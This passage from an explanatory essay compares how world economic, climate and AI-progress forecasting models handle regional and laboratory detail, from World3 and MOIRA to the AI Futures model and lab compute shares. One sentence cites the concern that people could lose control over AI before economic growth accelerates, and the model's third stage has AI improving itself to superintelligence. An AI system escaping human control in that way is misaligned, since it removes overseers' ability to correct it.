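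| United Nations | 15 | 45 | Are the UN's development targets achievable? | 1970 to 2000 |
| MOIRA | 106 countries | Detailed only for farming | What causes hunger, and what would reduce it? | To about 2010 |
| SARUM | 3, later 15 | 13 | Where will the world economy come under strain? | About 50 years |
| FUGI | About 15 | About 14 | Can rich and poor countries both industrialise? | To 1985 |

The Bariloche model, named after an Argentine research foundation, began as a reply to World3. Latin American critics objected that two thirds of humanity already lived with hunger, bad housing and disease, so a crisis in the next century was a worry for rich countries. They also thought that halting growth would make existing inequalities permanent. Their model has four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. From 1980, it divides each region's labour and capital between food,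 housing, education, other consumer goods and capital goods to maximise life expectancy at birth.

In effect, each region has a social planner, much like the one in GATE but with a different aim. Latin America meets its people's basic needs in the early 1990s and Africa does so in 2008. Asia still falls short in 2060, with a serious food shortage after the turn of the century. These dates describe what each region could achieve if every decision served that one aim, not what its governments would do. Splitting the world into four regions did not make the decision-making more realistic.

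Wassily Leontief, Anne Carter and Peter Petri built the United Nations model using input–output analysis, the method for which Leontief had won a Nobel Prize. The method starts from a table of how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product. If steelmakers need a certain amount of coal and electricity for each tonne, doubling steel output requires twice as much of both. The model has 175 equations for each of its fifteen regions, or 2,625 in total.

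The trade-off for this detail was that the model produces only snapshots for 1980, 1990 and 2000, each practically independent of the one before. A modeller can check whether the targets for 2000 are consistent with one another, but can't trace how investment in the 1980s would change what was possible in the 1990s.

### What the world average concealed

Leontief's team found that the UN's minimum growth targets would not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Income per person in developed countries was 12 times that in developing countries in 1970. Under the targets, it would grow by 3.5% a year in both groups, so the ratio would still be 12 in 2000. In a more ambitious scenario, income per person grows by 4.9% a year in developing countries and 3.3% in developed ones. The ratio after thirty years is then

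12 × (1.033 / 1.049)^30 ≈ 7.6

The team had chosen these rates to roughly halve the gap, which is a slightly generous description of a fall from 12 to 7.6.

A world average would have obscured this and given the wrong growth rate. Under the minimum targets, income per person grows by 3.5% a year in both developed and developing countries, while the population grows by 1% a year in developed countries and 2.5% in developing ones. If a quarter of the world's people live in developed countries at the start, average world income per person grows by only about 2.7% a year, because a rising share of people live in the poorer group.

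In MOIRA, the Dutch model, if policies stay the same, average food consumption rises from 50 to 68 kilograms of protein per person a year between 1975 and 2000, but the number of people below a minimum food standard also rises, from 350 million to 740 million. Consumption per person goes up by only 4 kilograms in southern Asia, compared with 45 in the developed countries. MOIRA could count hungry people because it divides each country's consumers into twelve groups, by income and by whether they depend on farming. Dividing the world into countries would not have been enough, because national averages can also hide hungry people.

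Representing trade between countries also changed conclusions about policy. In MOIRA, when people in rich countries eat less, the world price of food falls, farmers grow less, and supplies in the hungry countries do not improve. When rich countries instead pay for food purchases by the poor, at a cost of about 0.5% of their national income, hunger disappears, partly because the extra demand encourages farmers to produce more. With a single world stock of food and no prices, a modeller could easily have recommended that rich countries eat less, because that would seem to leave more food for the hungry.

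However, the gap can narrow without poorer regions gaining much. The Japanese FUGI team modelled a shift of investment from industrialised to developing countries. By 1985 the developing countries' share of world output was 16.9%, compared with 14.9% in the standard scenario. But their output was less than 3% higher, while output in the rest of the world was about 12% lower. Most of the change in shares came from the industrialised countries producing less, and they lost roughly $25 of output for every extra dollar produced in the developing ones. The result depends on FUGI's assumptions about investment, but nobody could have detected this loss from the shares alone.

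### The arithmetic of links

Adding regions increases the number of possible links much faster than the number of regions. Japan's exports to Europe are different from Europe's exports to Japan, so each direction counts separately:

number of directed pairs = regions × (regions − 1)

Ten regions form 90 pairs, counting each direction separately, and fifteen form 210. Going from ten regions to fifteen therefore increases the number of sets of regional accounts by 50% but the number of pairs by 133%. If a model has fourteen kinds of goods, as FUGI does, fifteen regions could have 2,940 separate trade flows.

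A modeller can avoid most of this by sending all trade through a common pool. Each region then needs only two links for each good, one for exports and one for imports.

| Regions | Directed pairs | Links through a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 15 | 210 | 30 |
| 106 | 11,130 | 212 |

The UN model adds up all regions' demand for imports, then divides the matching exports between regions according to estimated shares. MOIRA has a world food market in which the price adjusts until exports equal imports. Both methods are sensible if buyers don't care where a product comes from. Pooling trade keeps the differences between regions but leaves out most of the relationships between them. This makes both methods much less suitable for studying an embargo, since a region that sells only to a pool cannot refuse to supply a particular customer.

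### What the teams left out

Meadows and colleagues warn that a model's data requirements, mathematical difficulties and complexity grow rapidly as it becomes more detailed. Since budgets are limited, the team may then leave out whole sectors, or have too little time to test the model and document it. Features other than regions can also add to this burden. The Bariloche model has only four regions, but it took much longer to run than the ten-region Mesarovic–Pestel model because the computer had to search for the best use of labour and capital.

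Pollution was the most common omission. Of the seven models, only World3 and the UN model calculate it. Pestel's group in Hannover was responsible for an environmental sector, but the finished Mesarovic–Pestel model did not include one. The UN study had begun with a grant for work focused on environmental problems, and its model covered eight pollutants. Carter and Petri later removed the environmental sector from their own version because of data problems.

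World3, the Mesarovic–Pestel model and the Bariloche model calculate population from conditions such as food and income, whereas the other four take it from outside forecasts. MOIRA is one of those four, so 740 million people can be short of food in it without any effect on the death rate. It describes hunger in far more detail than the Mesarovic–Pestel model, but it could not have produced that model's result on child deaths in South Asia.

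None of the seven models includes war, disarmament or political stability, even though a model with separate countries seems the natural place for them. Most core team members were engineers, economists or natural scientists. Two political scientists worked on the Mesarovic–Pestel model, but in other roles. Several teams considered adding political and cultural factors but decided against it because they had no data, got no good suggestions from the social scientists they asked, or feared the model would seem less credible. Guetzkow (1987), in *Development and Utilization of Global/World Models in International Affairs*, reported that some economists and systems engineers had begun to work with other social scientists.

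Most of the newer models also covered a shorter period, so they appeared to disagree with World3 more than they did. Leontief's team found no insurmountable physical barrier to faster development within the twentieth century, and magazine articles claimed that this had discredited *The Limits to Growth*. But the collapse in World3's reference run comes in the twenty-first century, so a model that stops in 2000 can't confirm or refute it. Petri himself wrote that the UN study could not settle the debate about limits and was not designed to.

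The models also depended on a single United Nations database. Meadows and colleagues were surprised at how similar the seven teams' broad conclusions were, given their different politics and methods. The agreement is worth something, but less than seven independent studies would be, because errors that come from shared data don't cancel out. (Forecasters who rely on the same few public estimates of AI laboratories' computing power have a similar problem.)

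Outsiders often lacked the information to check the results. Donella Meadows wanted documentation that was clear to specialists and laypeople, easy to obtain and up to date. She wrote that no global model, including her own, had met all three conditions and that most had met none, which she called a disgrace. Participants at the conference agreed that another group should be able to run a model from its documentation and duplicate every published result.

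This is harder with more regions, because there is more to document, but still possible. The British SARUM team published excellent documentation and gave its model to anyone who wanted to run it. It also paid for criticism from the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex, the same group that had attacked *The Limits to Growth*.

### Lost breadth or sounder science?

The editors offer two interpretations of these changes. In the first, economists had become more influential and chose variables because their discipline normally used them, whether or not those variables mattered to the problem. When data were missing, economists tended to leave the variable out instead of estimating it by judgement. The models became more detailed but covered fewer subjects and shorter periods, and interest declined in the broad problems that had worried the Club of Rome.

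The editors then realised how clearly this account reflected their own biases, so they added a second version and invited readers to choose between the two. In the second version, the same changes are a healthy move towards better theory and stricter scientific practice. Modellers include a variable only if they have a good theoretical reason and enough data to estimate its effect, and they have replaced the zealotry and leaps of faith of the early models with prudence.

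The two versions describe the same facts, and which is more convincing depends on the model's purpose. Someone forecasting food imports over the next ten years benefits from well-estimated equations and loses little if the model leaves out slow changes in the climate or soil. But those omitted processes might be what stops growth, so for someone asking whether growth can continue for a century, a rough equation for pollution is more useful than input-output tables and careful estimates of trade.

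Neither version shows that regions caused the narrowing. The UN model had more sectors than any of the others and was one of the two that covered pollution. Its builders gave up continuity over time instead. MOIRA covered 106 countries but only one farm product. The seven models differed in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of adding regions from the effects of the builders' training, funding and choice of questions.

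### Where to put the detail

The conference agreed that modellers should choose methods to fit the problem, but not on whether models should be big or small, or built from the top down or the bottom up. In SARUM, for example, nine of the thirteen sectors concern agriculture, and the other four cover all other goods and services, including energy, minerals and machinery. Its builders put most of the detail in agriculture because they thought that feeding a growing population would be harder than supplying enough energy or minerals.

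Donella Meadows recommended starting with the simplest model that includes, however roughly, every factor that seems important to the question. The modeller then adds detail and better estimates until the model is realistic enough or half the budget is spent, which she thought more likely. The other half pays for documentation. With an unlimited budget, she said, she would try to limit it and spend any surplus on separate groups that study the same question using different methods and test one another's models.

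She had used a version of this approach in World3. Unsure how finely to divide the population by age, she built versions with 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups, compared their behaviour, and found that four were enough for the team's purposes. A modeller could also choose the number of regions this way, adding more until further divisions no longer change the results. But the modeller has to compare the results that matter for the question being studied. In the South Asian example, a modeller who compared only total population would have concluded that the five-year delay was harmless.

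Mesarovic preferred a flexible model with replaceable parts. His team could split Latin America or the Middle East into individual countries when a user needed it, and keep the rest of the world coarse. Meadows thought that general-purpose models built this way soon became too complicated even for their makers to understand. Replaceable parts save work when the question concerns one region. But splitting one region of a ten-region model into eight countries increases the number of units to seventeen and the number of directed pairs from 90 to 272, unless the eight countries deal with the outside world as a group.

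## What does the record say about coarse and detailed models?

The global modellers of the 1970s could not test whether dividing the world into regions improved a forecast, because the years they were forecasting had not happened yet. Economists have since tested directly whether forecasting the parts of a total separately improves the forecast, although over quarters rather than decades. They forecast the total from its own history, forecast it again by adding up separate forecasts of its parts, and check which forecast was closer to the actual figure.

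### Forecasting the euro area from its countries

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area*, ran such a test on the eleven countries that first adopted the euro. With data from 1982 to 1997, they forecast inflation, unemployment, industrial production and GDP one, two and four quarters ahead. (Four of the countries lacked quarterly GDP data, so the GDP test covers seven.) Their simplest method was an autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own recent values:

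future value = a + b × latest value + c × the value before that

They fitted this equation to the euro-area total and to each country separately, then averaged the country forecasts, weighting each by the country's share of GDP. To imitate real forecasting, they re-estimated every equation at each date from 1993 onwards, using only data up to that date.

The averaged country forecasts were more accurate in 10 of 12 cases. The table converts the published squared errors into typical errors and shows how they change when the forecast uses countries instead of the total.

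| Horizon | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −4% | −10% | −2% | −3% |
| Two quarters | +1% | −12% | −8% | −5% |
| Four quarters | −5% | −23% | −16% | +4% |

The gain from modelling countries separately was large for forecasts of unemployment and industrial production a year ahead, and small otherwise. Separate models helped because the countries' economies behaved differently. Marcellino and colleagues used three more elaborate kinds of equation to test whether the coefficients were the same for every country, and rejected that hypothesis in 11 of 12 cases.

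Adding countries helped much more reliably than adding variables. When each country's equation for GDP also included inflation and unemployment, the typical error a year ahead was about twice that of the plain euro-area autoregression, partly because GDP was unusually calm after 1993, which made the simplest method look better. The extra variables did help forecast unemployment. But across all the variables and horizons, no elaborate method beat the plain country autoregressions.

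Winning 10 of 12 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all twelve come from the same four and a half years. That period contains only 17 one-quarter forecasts and four non-overlapping yearly forecasts for each variable. If the cases were independent coin tosses, a score at least that good would come up about 2% of the time. The result did hold up under some changes of method. Country-by-country forecasts won 11 of 12 cases when the economists treated prices differently, and 8 of 9 with monthly data. Weighed against the mixed British results on employment described earlier, this is a moderate case for modelling the parts separately when they clearly differ.

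A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, propose keeping one equation for the total and adding some of the parts to it as predictors:

future total = a + b × latest total + c × latest value of a chosen part

Suppose energy prices jump and later push up the price of everything that goes by lorry. Separate autoregressions for energy, food and clothing miss this, because each uses only that category's past inflation. An equation based only on past total inflation can't distinguish a jump in energy prices from an equal rise spread over all prices. The combined equation adds past energy inflation as a predictor of the total, so it can distinguish them with one extra coefficient. In simulations, including parts this way improved accuracy, and Hendry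 and Hubrich found similar results for American inflation both before and after 1984. A forecaster of AI revenue could similarly keep one equation for the industry and add the leading laboratory's growth as a predictor.

### From quarters to decades

None of this transfers easily to a forecast for 2050. An autoregression mostly captures how quickly a disturbance fades. If half of a disturbance survives each quarter, about 6% of it is left after a year and 0.1% after two and a half years. After that, the forecast is just the past average growth rate. The method that best tracks temporary ups and downs will therefore do best in a contest over four quarters, but the accuracy of a forecast for 2050 depends on whether the average growth rate lasts.

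Changes in composition also have little time to matter in a short test, so short tests could understate the value of modelling the parts separately. The imaginary economy described earlier speeds up as its fast-growing part becomes a larger share of the whole. Its growth rate is only 0.6 percentage points higher in the second year than in the first, but almost 7 points higher after ten years.

They could equally understate the danger. Suppose an industry makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 10% a year, but a modeller thinks it grows by 15%. If the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year, the forecast of total output is about 0.25% too high after one year. After thirty years it is 94% too high, because the industry now makes up most of the forecast output. A modeller who had not separated out that industry could not have made this particular mistake.

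Hendry and Hubrich show theoretically that if the economy's behaviour shifts just as a forecaster makes a forecast, all the methods they compare become less accurate, but their ranking doesn't change. Such shifts are likely to be the main source of error over thirty years, so if their result holds over long horizons, the choice between coarse and detailed equations matters less there than it does over a year.

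Directly testing forecasts that span decades would be very slow, because four thirty-year forecasts that don't overlap take 120 years.

### World3 against fifty years of data

World3 is one of the few world models old enough to compare with decades of later data. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, checked three of the original scenarios against data for 1970 to 2000. He left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had used them to set the model's constants. The data fitted the "standard run", which ends in collapse, better than a scenario with sweeping technical improvements or one in which society deliberately stops growing.

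Some of the matches were close. By 2000, food per person was within about 5% of the standard run and industrial output per person within 15%. Population also matched well, but only because the model's errors in birth rates and death rates cancelled out. Checking population alone would have missed these errors, just as checking a correct world total can miss errors about every country in it.

A close match for population isn't much of an achievement, because smooth growth is easy to match. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and was adding roughly 75 million a year. Someone who assumed it would keep adding 75 million a year would have forecast 5.95 billion for 2000, which is about 3% too low. The euro area study compared every method with a simple autoregression, and World3 needs a similar comparison.

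In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the exercise with later data, the 2004 version of World3 and four scenarios. She applied two tests of fit to ten variables. The first allowed an error of up to 20% in a variable's latest level and 50% in its latest rate of change. The second allowed an average error of up to 20% since 1990. A scenario scored a point for a variable if it passed both tests and no other scenario fitted better.

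| Scenario | What eventually happens | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Rapid technical progress | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The points add up to 20 because several scenarios often tied. For two variables, food per person and the ecological footprint (a measure of humanity's demands on nature), no scenario passed both tests.

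The ordinary business-as-usual run no longer fit the data best. By the latest comparison, its industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, while the real figure was still rising. Food per person was a bigger problem for the model, moving in the opposite direction to the data in all four scenarios. Herrington notes, though, that when a variable changes very little, its modelled rate of change can look badly wrong even if its level is nearly right.

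### Why a good fit says little about the collapse

Of the two leading scenarios in that table, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. They fitted the data almost equally well because they had hardly separated yet. Herrington says that the four scenarios often differ little until 2020. Data from before then can show that the world grew roughly as World3 did, but not which way it will go next.

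Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if scenario A is right / probability of the data if scenario B is right)

The latest population figures in the scenario with pollution collapse and the scenario with rapid technical progress were both 5% below the data, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. In the stabilised world scenario, population was 11% below the data. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, an assumption based on the tolerance in these tests, the likelihood ratio between the pollution collapse and the stabilised world is about 1.13. Someone who began with a 50% probability for the collapse would move to 53%. Ten variables would not provide ten times as much evidence, because they influence one another and mostly rose together.

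The variables that cause the declines in World3, resources and persistent pollution, are the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that available data cannot easily test the model's assumptions about them. When Herrington compared the model's pollution variable with data on carbon dioxide and on discarded plastic, the business-as-usual figure was 20% too low on one measure and 64% too high on the other. For resources, she had to use the fraction still in the ground, which follows the same curve in both business-as-usual scenarios even though one starts with twice as much.

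Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to search for better values of 35 of World3's parameters. The new values reduced the overall error against up to fifty years of data by 18%. The recalibrated model still produces overshoot and collapse. Resource depletion causes the collapse between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about fifty years later than in the original model.

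Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%. The time needed to develop urban and industrial land falls from ten years to about six months, and the delay before persistent pollution has its effects grows from 20 years to more than 110. The fit for human welfare becomes twice as bad, even though the overall fit improves. The search seems to have used the model's flexibility to match a few smooth curves without discovering how the world works.

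The search also settled on different resource stocks depending on where it started, and starting from twice the usual stock gave a slightly lower total error. All the variants still ended in collapse, which Nebel and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But every variant used the same equations, so the exercise tested robustness only to the choice of numbers, not to the assumptions about technology and substitution that Nordhaus had attacked.

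Nebel and colleagues consider the recalibration valid only for the period of growth, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. They also warn readers not to rely on the timing of the peaks. World output has so far kept growing at close to 3% a year, which is slight evidence against a collapse this decade, but the stated period does not end until 2030.

They also argue that regional differences are too large for world averages to describe a collapse, and point to Earth4All, a newer model with regions and a measure of social tension. They may well be right, but their study doesn't compare World3's accuracy with that of a regional model, and neither do Turner's or Herrington's. The retrospective tests therefore show that a one-region model can track several world totals for decades, but not whether a regional one would have done better.

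### Climate models and the price of carbon

Climate economics allows a cleaner comparison, because economists have built coarse and detailed versions of the same model. The models, called integrated assessment models, link a physical process and an economy so that each affects the other. Nordhaus, the critic of World2, built the best-known one, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), in the early 1990s. Like Forrester, he treated the world as a single region. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. A social planner, like the one in GATE, decides how much to invest and how far to cut emissions.

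The planner's choices imply a carbon price, which is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide equal to the harm the tonne does:

carbon price = sum over future years of (discount factor × damage that year from one more tonne today)

Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, divided the world into regions in a model called RICE. They compared outcomes with no climate policy, with all regions cooperating, and with each region acting in its own interest. Emissions fell much further with cooperation than without it, and rich countries were potentially the biggest losers from cooperating.

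An example with ten identical regions shows why the gap arises. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, each region suffers $10 of it. Cooperating regions cut emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost $100, but a region acting alone stops at $10. If the cost of avoiding another tonne rises in proportion to the amount already avoided, regions acting alone make a tenth of the cuts they would make together.

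DICE's planner in effect builds in the assumption that every government cooperates. A forecaster using RICE can drop that assumption, so the extra detail can change the forecast. Later emissions data could show which model's forecast was closer.

RICE still represents each region by one average person, which hides any inequality within the region. *Inequality, Climate Impacts on the Future Poor, and Carbon Prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) splits the population of each of the twelve regions in a later version of RICE into five income groups, then varies how climate damage falls on them. The recommended carbon price is considerably higher when the poor bear a disproportionate share of the damage than when everyone loses the same fraction of income.

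Suppose, for example, that half of a region's people consume 10 units each and the other half 90, so the average is 50. Climate damage averages 0.5 units per person, and the harm a person suffers is proportional to the fraction of consumption lost, a common assumption for small losses.

| Who bears the damage | Loss to each poor person | Loss to each rich person | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
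| Everyone loses the same fraction | 0.1 units (1%) | 0.9 units (1%) | 1% |
| Everyone loses the same amount | 0.5 units (5%) | 0.5 units (0.6%) | 2.8% |
| The poor lose nine times as much | 0.9 units (9%) | 0.1 units (0.1%) | 4.6% |

Total damage is the same in every row. A model with one average person gives 1% each time, which is right only in the first row. In the last row, a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally would pay up to 4.6 times as much to avoid the damage, if everyone shared the cost in proportion to income.

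Dennig and colleagues suggest that this could matter as much for the carbon price as the dispute between Nordhaus and the economist Nicholas Stern over how much weight to give future generations. Nordhaus discounted future welfare by 1.5% a year and Stern by 0.1%, so Stern gave welfare a century from now about four times as much weight.

Even so, the higher price isn't evidence that the detailed model forecasts better. The three rows of the table have the same world output, and they could have the same emissions and temperature, so no record of those totals could distinguish them. The rows differ in the policy a planner would choose. The new recommendation depends partly on who loses most from floods, heat and failed harvests, which researchers can study. It also depends on a value judgement about how much more a lost dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one, which no forecasting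 record can settle.

Adding inequality does not always raise the recommended price, either. If cutting emissions cost every person the same amount, perhaps through more expensive fuel, the cost would burden the poor as heavily as the damage does in the second row. The planner's values for the cost of cutting emissions and the damage avoided would both be 2.8 times as large, so the recommended price would be the same as with one average person.

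## What changes when laboratories differ?

Nordhaus and Yang split the world into regions to drop the assumption that governments cooperate. Someone forecasting AI could split the industry into laboratories for the same reason. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has instead built its model around whichever laboratory is ahead. The model's inputs are one company's compute and staff rather than aggregates, but it has only one actor, so forecasters can't use it to predict what a rival would do if the leader slowed down.

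### One company's compute and researchers

The model grew out of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. The compute projections for the scenario come from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, and they multiply two trends:

growth in the leader's compute = growth in world compute × growth in the leader's share

| | World compute | Leader's share | Leader's compute |
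|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast, per year to the end of 2027 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 | about 3 times | about 1.3 times | about 4 times |

The share in the second row comes from dividing OpenAI's growth by the world's. Dean used OpenAI as an example of the leader and projected that its share of the world's compute would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. In 2025, world compute grew faster than Dean expected, while the leader's share grew more slowly. Epoch AI puts the share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, though it counts only chips that are already running.

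AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the leading company's compute and staff to forecast AI progress in three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which could replace the company's entire coding staff. The second ends with an AI that matches the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits.

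A reader's summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the equations. The company divides its compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. Software efficiency multiplies training compute, as in Davidson's model, and improves at this rate:

growth rate of software efficiency = (research taste × experiment throughput) / (software efficiency)^β

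A positive β means that improvements get harder to find. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and each has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling coding labour raises its effective quantity by only about 41%, and doubling experiment compute raises its effective quantity by about 57%. A company that automates all its coding therefore still has to wait for experiments to run. Research taste matters so much in the later stages because it multiplies the value of every experiment without using more chips.

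None of these equations includes a second company, so rivals affect the results only through the data. The forecasters originally set the requirement for an automated coder using the time-horizon record, which consists of the best models from several companies, each of which had learned from the others. The research inputs, however, are those of the leading company only.

This mismatch could lead a model to overstate the effect of the leader's own research. Suppose a company's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and half of that progress (measured in doublings) comes from ideas that rivals found. If AI then doubles the speed of the company's own research, its algorithms become about 5.2 times as efficient each year. A model that credits all the progress to the company's own staff would give a figure of 9 times.

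### When the leader automates its coding

METR had criticised the model for relying on time horizons, and suggested that METR's preferred kind of measure, how much AI speeds up work, could give much tighter estimates. The forecasters have since moved in that direction. In its second-quarter update of 2026, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to the speed-up that AI provides to software engineers at leading companies. It also uses time horizons and the revenue of the leading developer. The simplest version of the speed-up method needs three numbers:

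months to an automated coder = doubling time × log2((speed-up required − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the present speed-up is 2 times, that the required speed-up is 20 times, and that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, it would reach 20 times in 21 months, or roughly the spring of 2028 counting from the summer of 2026. If the present speed-up is only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months. If the present speed-up is the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported and the doubling time is three and a half months, it would take about nine months.

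The evidence for a short doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic. Surveys there found a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from the change in method.

All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the three methods are not independent, because the same people chose the inputs.

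The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

The dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the second-quarter update. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

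Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work Claude led.

These shares don't translate directly into speed. If 26% of the work no longer took any staff time because Claude did it, and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by about 35%, far less than the fourfold gain staff reported for coding. Code also varies in value. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures model passed on an estimate that AI was already writing over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, most of it low-value.

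The modelled leader therefore combines a compute forecast illustrated by OpenAI with a coding speed-up based partly on Anthropic, which could make the forecast too early. The error from compute is probably small, because OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and at Dean's growth rate a company's compute grows by that factor in under four months. By contrast, uncertainty about the present coding speed-up moves the forecast date by years.

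### Why follow the leader?

Kokotajlo argues against relying on world output because people could lose control over AI before growth accelerates. This is also a reason to model the leading laboratory. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the extra $21 billion is only about 0.02% of world output. A laboratory could automate its own research with little more effect on world output than that.

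In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that Europeans gained power over much of the world well before growth took off. A commenter pointed out that world population was already growing by 0.18% a year in 1700, twice the preceding rate in the series, so growth may have been accelerating while power shifted. Kokotajlo thought most of his argument against GDP also applied to the output of the most advanced country.

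That seems right for a contest between laboratories, since several of the strongest are in the same country, and that country's GDP can't show which one is ahead. But the reply weakens the precedent, and the argument also holds only if one laboratory is far enough ahead for its lead to matter.

If progress accelerates, a leading laboratory can pull further ahead even while its follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's progress with a six-month delay. When both gain 15 points a year on some index, the leader is 7.5 points ahead. If AI then makes the leader's research five times as fast, its lead grows to 37.5 points after half a year.

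### How far apart are they?

The table shows how much of the world's computing power each of the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, taking the world total as 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Laboratory | Median estimate, millions | 90% interval, millions | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
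| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

These shares can change quickly while the total stays the same. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on end-of-2025 figures, that deal alone would give Anthropic almost five times as much compute as SpaceXAI, up from about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and some outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have similar data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

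More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The best score rises by 15 points a year, which is only about two points in seven weeks.

The public ranking may also be out of date. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. That delay is nearly as long as the average time between changes in the lead, so the company with the best published score may not have the best model.

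Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are somewhat further behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI described models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model 4 months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leading models can, and a model 7 months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long.

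Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. The leading company has changed frequently, which supports his view, at least for models that outsiders can test.

### What the best score hides

A smooth trend in the best score can come from laboratories whose own progress is uneven. For example, two laboratories might each release one model a year, six months apart, and improve by 15 points each time. The best score would then rise by 7.5 points every half year, and the lead would change with every release. Someone who looked only at the best scores would see steady growth of 15 points a year and might think a single company was improving steadily.

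The number of competitors also affects the record. If laboratories' scores vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of two laboratories would be expected to score about 3 points above the average, and the best of five about 6. Adding three laboratories to the first two would therefore raise the record by as much as two or three months of ordinary progress, even if no laboratory got better at research. Real laboratories share ideas and suppliers, so the effect is probably smaller.

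The best score from any laboratory is still the right series for predicting when a capability will first exist. It misleads forecasters who use it to predict what would happen if one company stopped competing or two merged.

### Duplication, copying and secrecy

Splitting the same resources between laboratories can change how fast the whole industry moves. Consider five laboratories that each make ten discoveries a year. If six of the ten are the same everywhere, the industry makes 26 different discoveries:

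6 shared + 5 × 4 unique = 26

If the laboratories keep everything secret, each can use only its own ten. If they copy everything from each other, each can use all 26. A merged laboratory that avoided all duplication might make 50, though it might also abandon lines of research that competitors would have tried.

Copying also sets a limit on how far behind a follower falls. Suppose the leader's research adds 15 points a year, while the follower's own research adds 9, and the follower also closes two thirds of the gap each year by copying. The gap stops growing when

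9 + (2/3) × gap = 15

so it settles at 9 points, or about seven months of the leader's progress. If the leader became more secretive and halved the rate of copying, the gap would grow to 18 points. The follower would eventually advance by 15 points a year again, but from more than a year behind.

Secrecy therefore lengthens the leader's advantage but slows the industry by making laboratories repeat each other's work. Copying could slow research too, if companies invest less in discoveries that rivals will soon have. The AI Futures model can't separate these effects, because it has one stock of software efficiency and one company improving it.

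### A race to build the first AI

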